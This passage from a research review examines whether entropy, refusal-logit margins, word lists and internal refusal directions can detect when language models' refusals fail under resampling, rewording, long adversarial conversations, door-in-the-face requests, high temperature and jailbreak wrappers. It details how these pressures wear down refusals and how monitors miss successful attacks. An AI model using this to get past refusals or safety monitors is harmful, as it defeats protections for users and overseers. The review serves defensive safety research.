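Entropy over a prompt can be good evidence that the prompt belongs to a known type if the operator has examples of that type and of ordinary traffic. This helps the operator decide which prompts to inspect more closely. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to choose which of 17,297 prompts to send to Llama Guard. With the first version of Llama Guard, this avoided 42 percent of the calls while the F1 score stayed about the same, at 0.82 compared with 0.81.

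Entropy over the prompt is much weaker evidence about a refusal than about the prompt itself. If a user sends the same prompt ten times and gets nine refusals and one harmful answer, the entropy over the prompt is the same each time, apart from numerical noise. Many of the prompts in Larsen's study drew both refusals and compliant answers, and no score computed from the prompt alone could have predicted which answers would comply.

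Such a score might still track the compliance probability, which also depends only on the prompt, the model and its settings. But a model may not always refuse a prompt it recognises as harmful. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes a pattern of activity in earlier parts of the network that often persists even when an attack suppresses the refusal signal at the end. A detector based on this activity could correctly flag a prompt as harmful even though the model answers it. To show that prompt entropy tracks refusals, a study would have to take only harmful prompts, label each by whether the model answered or refused it, and find that entropy distinguishes the two groups.

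## What changes over repeated attempts

Someone who keeps trying after a refusal may succeed because the model has become more likely to comply. Or the model may have had a small chance of complying all along, and one of the attempts happened to get a compliant response. Entropy might reveal a change in the probability of compliance, but it can't reveal a lucky attempt, because luck doesn't change the output distribution.

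### Resampling the same prompt

When a user sends the same prompt *n* times and the compliance probability is *p*, the chance that at least one try succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the model's chance *p* of complying on each try is 5 percent, at least one of 20 tries succeeds 64 percent of the time. The model is no more likely to comply on the twentieth try than on the first, and its first-token entropy is the same on every try.

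| Compliance probability | Decision entropy (nats) | At least one success in 20 tries | Tries needed for a better-than-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 2% | 693 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 18% | 69 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 64% | 14 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 99% | 4 |

A decision entropy of 0.008 nats is too small to notice among ordinary variation in wording, yet a user who makes 693 attempts will probably get an answer. So even an operator who knows that a model's low entropy comes from refusing can use it to predict only the next response. Whether the user eventually gets an answer also depends on how many times they try.

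Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests without jailbreak prompts. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 and compared them with a single greedy answer. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer (%) | 10,000 sampled answers (%) |
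|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of these may be judge errors. If the judge mislabelled one refusal in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63 percent of requests a "harmful" answer, though the low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such mistakes are rarer than that. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer but differ by ten points after 10,000 answers.

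Larsen drew far fewer answers but covered more prompts. At temperature 1, with five answers per prompt, 13 to 24 percent of prompts changed label, depending on the model. This is better evidence of what redrawing alone does than the share over all 20 settings, which mixes four temperatures. Many of the changes were between refusing and partly answering. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts that changed label over all 20 settings fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

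Flip rates also depend on how many answers the researcher draws. If a model has a 5 percent chance of complying each time, a set of five answers will include both refusals and compliance 23 percent of the time, and a set of 20 will include both 64 percent of the time. Two studies that draw different numbers of answers could therefore report very different instability for the same model.

Most prompts in Larsen's study never flipped, and the unstable ones were mostly about a few subjects. He called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared the most common label. Of 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89 percent were unstable, compared with none of 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models answer inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

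He also estimated how many tries a user would need. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 answers complied, and the median estimate for those combinations was two tries. This makes refusals look weaker than they usually are, because it leaves out the other 87 percent of combinations. In many of those, the model probably complies too rarely for it to show up in 20 answers, as the results from Angell and colleagues suggest.

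Neither study reports entropy, so it isn't known whether the prompts with higher first-token entropy are the ones that flip. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen predicted which prompts were unstable from features of their wording, such as average word length and the number of sensitive terms, with an AUROC of 0.73. Entropy would have to do better than this baseline to be worth computing.

A study that recorded entropy over repeated tries could also find a trend even if no prompt had changed. Suppose half of a set of requests have a fixed compliance probability of 0.20 and half have 0.01, and users stop once they get an answer. On the first try, 10.5 percent succeed and the decision entropy averages 0.28 nats. After ten failed tries, nearly 90 percent of the remaining requests are those with the 0.01 probability, so only 3 percent succeed on the eleventh try and the average entropy falls to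 0.10 nats. This drop could be mistaken for the model becoming more likely to refuse each request.

### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues report that rewording a request, even without intending an attack, can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A shift from 0.001 to 0.1 would raise the decision entropy from 0.008 to 0.33 nats. An operator might well notice that increase if the variety of wording in the model's outputs stayed the same.

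*Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026) found that as requests moved further from their original wording, token entropy tended to rise and internal refusal signals weakened, while the spread of meanings across sampled answers often peaked midway.

A midway peak in the spread of meanings is expected if indecision is greatest at intermediate compliance. The rise in token entropy is harder to interpret. Token entropy is averaged over whole answers, so it could rise simply because more of the sampled answers complied. The new wording could also have raised entropy for reasons unrelated to refusal. First-token entropy would at least not depend on which answers were sampled.

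Sometimes a reworded request gets an answer because it no longer asks for the same thing. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, started with requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that a model had refused in some tries and answered in others. None came from the study's set of clearly harmful prompts. In 265 cases, Jordan asked instead for an explanation of the same topic, and in 263 of them the model answered all four times. The models were answering a different and more acceptable question, not giving up a refusal of the original one. Their decision entropy would still have fallen, because they went from sometimes refusing to answering every time.

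### Persisting in one conversation

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations much further than most studies do. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about building a weapon. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

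Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth answer and depth 101 is its 51st. They ran two experiments:

- In short conversations, the model wrote two answers to every message and the simulated user wrote two replies to every answer, down to depth 11. Each of these trees contains 2,048 complete conversations, and Salmani and Lewis built ten trees for each model and request.
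- In long conversations, the model and the simulated user each wrote one message at a time, down to depth 101. There were 2,500 of these for each model and request.

The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First answer (%) | Depth 11 (%) | Depth 101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100 | 55 | 38 |
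| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapon | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapon | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The decline began around depth 3 or 4, at about the model's second answer, and slowed later. The starting rates are the least certain figures because each tree contains only two first answers, so ten trees contain 20. If all 20 were safe, the true rate could still be as low as 86 percent, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain a later rate of 61 percent or less.

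Having more chances to comply can't explain the decline either. If the probability of compliance stayed fixed, more conversations would contain at least one unsafe answer as attempts accumulated, but the share of safe answers at each depth would stay level. That share fell, so persistence must have changed the probability in at least some conversations.

Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard label the simulated user's messages, which generally became safer as the conversations went on. After depths of 30 to 40, about half or more of these messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's answers kept getting less safe. If only the latest message mattered, the answers should have become safer too. They suggest that earlier requests and concessions make further compliance more likely because they stay in the text the model reads. They also point out that a message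 can look harmless by itself but continue the original request by referring back to it, so the evidence that the conversation's history matters is suggestive but not conclusive.

The study was also limited to two requests and one judge, whose labels may depend on the hostile conversation around an answer. It did not include a comparison with long, harmless conversations that end in a harmful request. The number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers all changed together, and Salmani and Lewis say they can't separate the effects of each.

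Salmani and Lewis didn't measure entropy, and it can't be inferred from the safe-response rate. A rate of 50 percent could mean that the model is undecided in every conversation, with a decision entropy of 0.69 nats each time, or that it nearly always refuses in half of the conversations and nearly always complies in the other half, with a decision entropy near zero. The trees could distinguish these cases because they contain pairs of answers to the same conversation. The two answers will disagree half the time if the model is undecided everywhere, and almost never if each conversation has settled. Salmani and Lewis don't report how often the paired answers disagreed.

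In *SafeDialBench*, Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025) found a later decline. Their benchmark has 4,053 conversations of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English, and a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10. For one type of attack, safety scores fluctuated over the first three turns and then fell markedly after the fourth, most of all on ethics and aggression.

That decline has a different meaning from the one in Salmani and Lewis's study. Human annotators wrote the user's messages in advance and steered them towards an attack, so later messages may have been harder to handle. The earlier answers in each conversation also came from the benchmark rather than the model under test, so a model could be influenced by them but couldn't be following its own earlier concessions. Because Cao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, their scores show little about how likely each model was to answer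 differently.

A model that gives way can also recover. *SPINE* (2026) measured how models respond to sustained pressure over many turns. The models resisted unethical requests better than false claims, and those better at resisting pressure were also more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving in. A falling average can therefore hide conversations that move in both directions, which is another reason to measure refusal and entropy at every turn and not just at the beginning and end.

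### Asking for less after a refusal

The effect of an earlier refusal varies by model. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In people, the refusal makes the smaller request more likely to succeed. Jordan's smaller requests each asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution, and the larger ones asked for an insulting and supposedly objective ranking of all its members. Jordan put 60 such questions to nine commercial models, ten times in each condition. An answer counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed. The table gives compliance with the smaller request for five of the nine models.

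| Model | Asked directly (%) | After a harmless question (%) | After a refused larger request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Opus 5 and three other Anthropic models complied more often after refusing the larger request. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often. The changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant.

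These figures also show how little entropy can reveal about a large change in compliance. If every question had the average compliance probability, Opus 5's decision entropy would go from 0.60 to 0.64 nats while its compliance more than doubled, because 29 and 66 percent lie on either side of the peak at 50 percent. Gemini's would drop from 0.56 to 0.09 nats. An operator watching for a rise in entropy would see almost nothing in the model that had become much more compliant. (Compliance surely varied between questions, so the true averages would be lower.)

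Jordan's questions weren't dangerous, and the gains didn't carry over to refusals of prompts from public benchmarks. None of the six models tested on those prompts complied significantly more after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show what happened to the models' distributions.

The harmless question reduced later compliance in all nine models, so an extra turn can change a model's answer even when that turn contains no pressure and no refusal. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in OLMo-3 7B at an early stage of training, before it became a chat model. The researchers gave the model an earlier answer containing a verdict, then had the user make a neutral remark. The model abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 0.46.

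### Entropy from turn to turn

No published study appears to record entropy turn by turn together with whether the model refused. The closest is Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, which tracks mean per-token entropy over conversations in which a user reveals a harmless task piece by piece. After each answer, their system computes the change from the previous one:

$$\Delta\bar{H}^{(t)} = \bar{H}^{(t)} - \bar{H}^{(t-1)}$$

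Here *t* is the turn. If the rise exceeds a set threshold, the system has the model rewrite all the user's messages as a single prompt and starts a new conversation from it. In conversations that gave the task piece by piece, Llama-3.1-8B solved 25.9 percent of a set of database tasks without this system and 64.3 percent with it.

Restarting might help regardless of when it happens, so Khalid and colleagues also tested restarts at random and after every five pieces of information. On tasks that required calls to other software, restarts triggered by entropy improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for random restarts and 8.5 for regular ones, and there were fewer of them. On the database tasks, their advantage over regular restarts was larger (40.0 points against 26.1), but they also happened more than twice as often. Each comparison used only 50 questions, but the results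 suggest that a rise in entropy between turns gives some indication of when a model has lost track of a task.

The same rise in entropy during an adversarial conversation could come from confusion, and a confused model might keep refusing.

### Why entropy could change without the decision changing

Conversations can also change a model's entropy in more mechanical ways. The effects below are plausible given how language models predict text, but none of the studies of repeated attempts isolates them.

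Repeated phrases should lower entropy because a language model picks up patterns from its context. If a conversation already contains four answers that begin "I can't help with that", a fifth becomes easier to predict. Refusals then vary less in wording, and first-token entropy falls even if the probability of compliance stays the same.

This effect could even hide a weakening refusal. Suppose that the refusing openings have an entropy of 0.8 nats at the first turn and 0.1 nats at the fifth, because the model has started repeating itself. Complying openings have an entropy of 1.5 nats throughout. If the compliance probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10 over the same turns, splitting the entropy into its parts gives

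$$H_1 = 0.10 + 0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 1.5 \approx 0.91$$

$$H_5 = 0.33 + 0.90 \times 0.1 + 0.10 \times 1.5 \approx 0.57$$

The model is five times as likely to comply, yet its first-token entropy has fallen by more than a third.

Earlier answers that complied could have a similar effect. If the model has already given two parts of an answer, a third in the same format is predictable. Entropy might rise when the model first wavers between refusing and complying, then fall again as compliance becomes routine. Salmani and Lewis's long conversations continued after unsafe answers, so entropy measured at depth 101 could be low in the conversations where refusal had failed most completely.

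A longer conversation can raise or lower entropy. More context usually makes the next word easier to predict, and for text drawn from a single source, information theory guarantees this on average. But a conversation that repeats the same demand 50 times is unlike most of the text that models are trained on, and unfamiliar input could make the model's predictions less certain.

The length of an answer can also affect its mean entropy. Suppose a model first refuses with a 20-token stock sentence that averages 0.1 nats per token. After the user objects, the model repeats the sentence and adds 180 tokens of explanation that average 0.6 nats. The mean rises from 0.10 to 0.55 nats, even though the model refused both times. That increase is about as large as the gaps that Shen and colleagues found between safe and harmful answers.

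## Whether measuring the refusal directly works better

Unlike entropy, the refusal margin depends on which words the probability falls on. To calculate it, one adds up the probability of the openings that refuse (the set *R*), does the same for the openings that comply (the set *C*), and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

$$m = \ln\frac{\sum_{i \in R} p_i}{\sum_{i \in C} p_i}$$

The margin is positive when refusing openings are more likely than complying ones and negative when complying ones are more likely. The two made-up distributions below assign the same four probabilities to different openings.

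| | Mostly refusing | Mostly complying |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| "I'm sorry" | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "Sure" | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| "Here is" | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Refusal margin | 2.94 | −2.94 |

The first model refuses 95 percent of the time and the second complies 95 percent of the time. Their entropies are equal, but their margins have opposite signs.

If every opening belongs to one of the two sets and settles the outcome, the margin also gives the compliance probability:

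$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The decision entropy then depends only on the size of the margin, not its sign. The margin is also more sensitive when the model is very likely to refuse. As the compliance probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the margin falls from 6.9 to 4.6, while the decision entropy rises by only 0.05 nats. If probability moves from "I cannot" to "I'm sorry", the output's entropy can change a lot while the margin stays the same.

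All of this assumes that we know which openings begin a refusal and which begin a compliant answer. In practice, researchers use word lists to tell them apart, and most of the margin's problems come from these lists.

### Following the margin through an answer

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, wanted to see how a refusal fails while the model is writing, so they computed a version of the margin at every position. Their lists have 26 refusal entries, such as "I can't", "Sorry", "policy" and "illegal", and 21 compliance entries, such as "Sure", "Here's", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". They break the entries into tokens, ignore the order of the tokens, and average the ten highest logits in each list:

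$$S_t = \operatorname{mean}_{10}(z_C) - \operatorname{mean}_{10}(z_R)$$

The sign is the reverse of the refusal margin's, so a higher score favours compliance.

The score averages logits rather than adding probabilities, so it can't be converted into a compliance probability, and a score of zero doesn't mean even odds. If one of ten refusing tokens rises by 5 logits, for example, its odds against any other token increase about 150-fold, but the average rises by only 0.5. Just before the first token, the average score for harmful prompts was positive for every model and attack tested, including two cases in which only 5 percent of attacks succeeded.

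Raw scores also differ between models. Park and colleagues deal with this by placing successful attacks on a scale between two reference groups:

$$RP = \frac{S_{\text{success}} - S_{\text{harmful}}}{S_{\text{harmless}} - S_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average score over all harmful prompts under one attack, whether or not the attack succeeded, and $S_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average over harmless requests in the same attack format. In one case on Llama, the two averages over whole answers were −0.11 and 0.72, and successful attacks had a relative position of 0.84, which corresponds to a score of about 0.59. The successful attacks therefore scored closer to the average harmless request than to the average harmful one. This comparison is better than one between attacks and ordinary questions, because both groups contain the same strange text.

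They calculated the position twice, once from the score just before the first token and once from the average over the answer. The two numbers are the coordinates of each combination of model and attack on a plane. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters against three kinds of attack: one spread over several turns, one with an optimised suffix and one with a fictional template. Each combination had 60 harmful prompts, for a total of 720.

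Attacks with similar success rates often had different effects on the logits. The template attack succeeded 55 percent of the time on Llama and 58 percent on Qwen, but the points representing its effects on the two models were 0.57 units apart, where one unit is the distance between the reference groups. The 95 percent interval for that distance was wide, from 0.24 to 1.03, but the median distance over all nine pairs with similar success rates was also 0.57. Refusals evidently don't all fail in the same way, so a single pattern in the logits is unlikely to mark every failure.

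The calibration can't serve as a warning because computing it requires knowing which attacks succeeded. It also becomes less informative as attacks succeed more often. Since the harmful average includes the successes, the numerator equals the failure rate times the difference between successful and failed attacks. At a success rate of 80 percent, only a fifth of that difference remains.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

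The uncalibrated score can be used as a warning, and Park and colleagues tested how well it separated the 285 successful attacks from the 435 failures. Every prompt was harmful, so detecting harmful requests wouldn't be enough to separate the two groups. The table gives the AUROC over all 720 prompts and the average of the AUROCs calculated separately for 12 combinations of model and attack.

| Measure | All prompts together | Average within combinations |
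|---|---|---|
| Score before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Mean score over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| First position with a score below zero | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Mean score over the whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The first column overstates performance because success rates ranged from 5 to 80 percent, so a measure could rank prompts fairly well just by telling the combinations apart. Within combinations, the first position below zero did slightly worse than a search of the text for refusal phrases. The second column probably overstates performance too, because the direction of each measure was chosen separately for each combination. Results also varied widely. Under the suffix attack, the first position below zero had an AUROC of 0.987 on Llama, from only five successes, and 0.519 on Qwen.

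The exact word lists seem to matter little, at least on Llama. On 60 prompts with that model, Park and colleagues tried four altered lists, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.018, even when they kept only five entries. When they sampled the same prompt repeatedly, the first drop below zero came at a similar time in each sample. Comparing the two lists was important because their average logits rise and fall together. On 11 of the 12 combinations, the refusal list alone had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.787 for the difference between the lists. With two other judges, the early measures had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.82.

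The labels are a weaker part of the study. Two of the researchers rated 240 answers, deliberately including many on which the automatic judges disagreed. They classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. Llama Guard, the main judge, agreed with them on 102 of the 132 clear cases.

They also tried using the score to block harmful answers. If it hadn't fallen below zero within the first five tokens, the system stopped the answer and gave a standard refusal. Attack success fell from 39.6 to 13.1 percent, and the rule blocked no answers to ordinary harmless requests. The second result is odd because, if a score below zero means refusal, a helpful answer should stay above zero and trigger the rule. The score must have dropped below zero early in those answers too.

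The rule also stopped 46 percent of harmless requests written in an attack format. A stricter version stopped only 12.6 percent of these, but it lowered attack success by 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original. Both rates of stopping harmless requests are a problem for someone who keeps asking harmless questions in an unusual way. The attack spread over several turns was the one most like repeated adversarial prompting in one conversation, and the original rule did not change its success rate on any of the four models.

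### Does entropy add anything to the margin?

Park and colleagues compared the margin with entropy on 60 Llama prompts. The mean score had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.898 for entropy. The compliance list alone matched the full score. The size of the logits, a control with no obvious connection to refusal, had an AUROC of 0.441.

Entropy did well here, and the gap is too small to settle which measure is better. If only one of the 60 prompts was a successful attack, it would produce exactly these AUROCs: the mean score would rank 55 of the 59 failed attacks below the success and entropy would rank 53, so the margin's whole advantage would come from two failed attacks. A dozen successes would also fit the AUROCs.

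A second check covered the suffix attack on Qwen, where the margin had failed to distinguish successes from the average harmful prompt. Entropy barely distinguished them either, differing by 0.077 standard deviations. That average included the 46 successes, so the difference between successes and the 14 failures would be about four times as large, roughly 0.33. With so few failures, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

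These comparisons don't show that entropy adds information once the margin is known. Park and colleagues assessed the two measures separately and didn't report a prediction that combined them. A combination of 13 features of the score reached an AUROC of 0.826, but entropy wasn't one of them.

In theory, adding entropy to the margin should help little. If the margin is exact and a response's opening determines whether the model complies, the margin already determines the probability of compliance, so entropy could help only by making up for a poor measurement. Suppose the refusal list covers 0.10 of the probability, the compliance list covers 0.02, and openings in neither list account for the other 0.88. The margin is 1.6, which suggests a fairly reliable refusal but ignores most of what the model might write. High entropy could hint at this problem, but the uncovered probability of 0.88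 would show it more directly.

### A single phrase or token

A simpler proxy uses one refusing phrase and no compliance list. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied how training examples changed Llama-3.2-3B's inclination to refuse. They measured that inclination by the log-probability of starting the answer with "I can't", adding together the versions with straight and curly apostrophes.

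They labelled the model's answers to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and found 3,516 refusals. The phrase opened about 88 percent of these, all but roughly 420. On a balanced sample, its log-probability had an AUROC of 0.764. A phrase can open most refusals and still rank prompts imperfectly, because its probability can be fairly high on prompts that the model ends up answering, or low on prompts that it refuses in other words.

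The 0.764 may also partly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, since nearly three quarters of the prompts the model answered were harmless and the balanced sample may not have corrected for this.

Measuring the probability of only one refusal phrase also has one of the same weaknesses as measuring entropy. A drop in the probability of "I can't" doesn't show whether the model now complies or refuses in other words.

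The first token is an even simpler proxy for refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested how specific it was to refusals, using open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5 percent of refusals and 1.7 percent of other answers began with "I". In Qwen3-8B, 94.4 percent of refusals and 0.8 percent of other answers began with "I" or "As".

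Refusals were rare in these data, so the proxy is less reliable than those percentages suggest. Among answers that began with the chosen token, about 87 percent were refusals for Llama and 60 percent for Qwen. The check was also partly circular, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't". A polite refusal that began with "The" would have counted as an answer. In ordinary conversation, where people ask a model for opinions or personal letters, helpful answers would presumably begin with "I" much more often.

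### What word lists miss

Park and colleagues used only English words. A model refusing in Chinese would give those words little probability, so the score would depend on the logits of unlikely English tokens. Park and colleagues suggest making a list for each language, which seems feasible, but someone would have to check each list against labelled answers.

Refusals that politely redirect the user are harder to catch with a list of openings, because an offer of related help can start like any helpful answer. Howard and colleagues learned a list of refusal openings for each of seven models, and the lists missed between 2.5 percent of refusals (Llama-3.1-8B) and 20.3 percent (Qwen2.5-7B). A longer list would catch more refusals but might include openings that the model also uses when it complies.

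A model can also refuse after a compliant opening, although this was rare in the refusals that Howard and colleagues examined. A first-token margin would classify such an answer as compliance, while a margin computed at later positions might detect the refusal. But using later positions introduces other errors. In half of the successful multi-turn attacks on Qwen in Park and colleagues' study, the average score indicated refusal even though Llama Guard had labelled the answer harmful.

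Word lists learned from data can pick up the topics of the questions. Park and colleagues searched for words that distinguished compliant answers from a group of refusals and harmless answers, and the second group's list included "sleep", "cooking" and "solar", which came from the topics of the harmless questions. Word lists learned on one kind of attack had an average AUROC of about 0.65 on other kinds, compared with above 0.89 on the same kind.

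A list of opening words can also fail because of the answer's format. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama multiple-choice questions whose open-ended versions it usually refused, and told it to reply with a single letter. The probability of opening with "I" fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. The correct letter had a probability of about 0.75, but "B" would not count as compliance under a list built around "Sure" and "Here's".

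### Flattening the distribution on purpose

A new prompt usually changes both the logits and the entropy, so it is hard to tell whether flattening the probabilities can itself cause a refusal to fail. Raising the temperature separates the two changes because it flattens the probabilities without changing the logits for a given text.

Suppose one refusing opening has a logit 6 higher than the only complying opening. The model complies 0.25 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 4.7 percent at temperature 2. The margin falls from 6 to 3, but it can't change sign at any temperature. If there are 50 complying openings, each 6 logits below the refusing one, the same temperature change raises the probability of compliance from 11 to 71 percent. Flattening the distribution is therefore more dangerous when many unlikely openings comply, though sampling methods that discard very unlikely tokens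 limit the effect.

Howard and colleagues used such methods when they tested seven models on prompts that each model had refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9 percent of samples were still coherent refusals. For 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent non-refusal. Some of these non-refusals were harmless, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts.

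The failures seem to be concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had the same 8 percent chance of losing its refusal on each try, 57 percent would lose it at least once in ten tries. The ten-sample figure is lower partly because it leaves out lost refusals that were incoherent text.

Most of the damage probably begins in the opening words. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43 percent of samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal.

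Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which protects the opening of the answer. The model first writes the start of its greedy answer. If this start matches a known refusal, the system completes and returns the greedy answer. Otherwise, it discards this start and samples at the high temperature as usual. The share of refusals preserved rose from 91.9 to 98.3 percent, and the share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent.

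Flattening can therefore cause refusals to fail, which supports watching entropy. But the model's scores for the prompt had not moved towards compliance, and choosing the most likely tokens brought most of the refusals back. A jailbreak prompt can change the scores so that the most likely answer complies. A rise in entropy looks much the same in both cases, so an operator would need the margin at a fixed temperature to tell them apart.

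### Refusal inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can avoid word lists. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in open chat models depends largely on a single direction in the hidden state. This refusal direction is the average hidden state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it suppresses refusals, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.2-3B with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. The model refused none of the harmful prompts when they removed the direction, and refused 94 percent of the harmless ones when they added it.

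Such measures can outperform the margin. In Park and colleagues' data, a measure based on the refusal direction over the whole answer had an average AUROC of 0.826 for predicting successful attacks, compared with 0.744 for the word-list score. The advantage was large on Mistral and Qwen, but the word lists did better on Llama. However, the direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, so it may partly measure whether the model recognises harm.

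In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to separate recognising harm from refusing. They used the logit lens to compute the refusal margin at each layer, as the log ratio of refusing to complying tokens. Each layer updates the hidden state twice, first through attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then through a component called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Across 18 pairs of base and chat models, information about harm was easiest to read from the attention updates, especially in early layers, and was already present in the base models. In the chat models, the MLP updates accounted for most of the increase in the margin on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. The final quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64 percent of the positive part of that increase, compared with 23 percent in the base models.

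In some successful attacks, the signs that the model had recognised harm stayed fairly strong, but the margin increased little. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* describes much the same pattern.

In six reasoning models, the MLP updates added little to the margin a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain of thought, but a lot just before the visible answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chain of thought often determines whether a model refuses. The two results are compatible, because the chain of thought can determine that the model will refuse before words like "sorry" become likely. For these models, a margin measured during the reasoning could therefore fail to show a refusal that the model is already going to give.

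## What a convincing test would require

To show that entropy reveals a lost refusal, a study would have to measure entropy before the model answers, record whether the model then refuses or complies, and check that entropy predicted the outcome. Many entropy studies recorded only whether the prompt was harmful. That can make a score look good for the wrong reason, as with the entropy trends that failed on harmless prompts resembling harmful ones.

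### Labelling what the model did

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that a score that detects harmful prompts well can even rank successful attacks below failed ones. Their score was based on attention rather than entropy. They inserted a few learned vectors near the operator's instructions and measured how much of the model's attention at the end of the prompt went to those vectors. A classifier trained on labelled prompts turned these measurements into a harmfulness score. The advantage of this method, which they call active attention probing, is that the place of measurement stays the same when someone adds text to a request.

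One experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written in a plain version and a version with added jailbreak text, called a wrapper. Llama-3.1-8B answered all 400 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

| | Plain | With a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful against failed attempts | 0.128 | 0.220 |

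The wrapper made harmful answers more common and lowered the harmfulness score of the prompts that produced them. When Luo and colleagues set the filter's threshold to give about 5 percent false alarms, it blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

An AUROC of 0.220 is informative, since reversing the score would give 0.780. But a filter can't use the reversed score, because harmless requests have the lowest original scores and the filter would block them first. A score based on refusal logits showed the same reversal, probably because harmful prompts raise the logits of refusing words, but those logits stay low in the attacks that succeed. A low value then means that the model will answer, which is useful only if something else shows that the request is harmful.

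Luo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the same internal measurements which wrapped requests would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.930, falling to 0.875 on a family of wrappers it hadn't seen and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts. The model's internal state therefore contained information about the outcome before the answer began. Entropy might contain some too, but testing that would require a study that labels outcomes.

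The 0.220 is uncertain because it is based on 27 successes, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.109 to 0.343. The reversal also appeared when Qwen answered the prompts. On Mistral, which complied with 68 percent of the plain harmful requests, the scores were closer to chance.

### How far judges disagree

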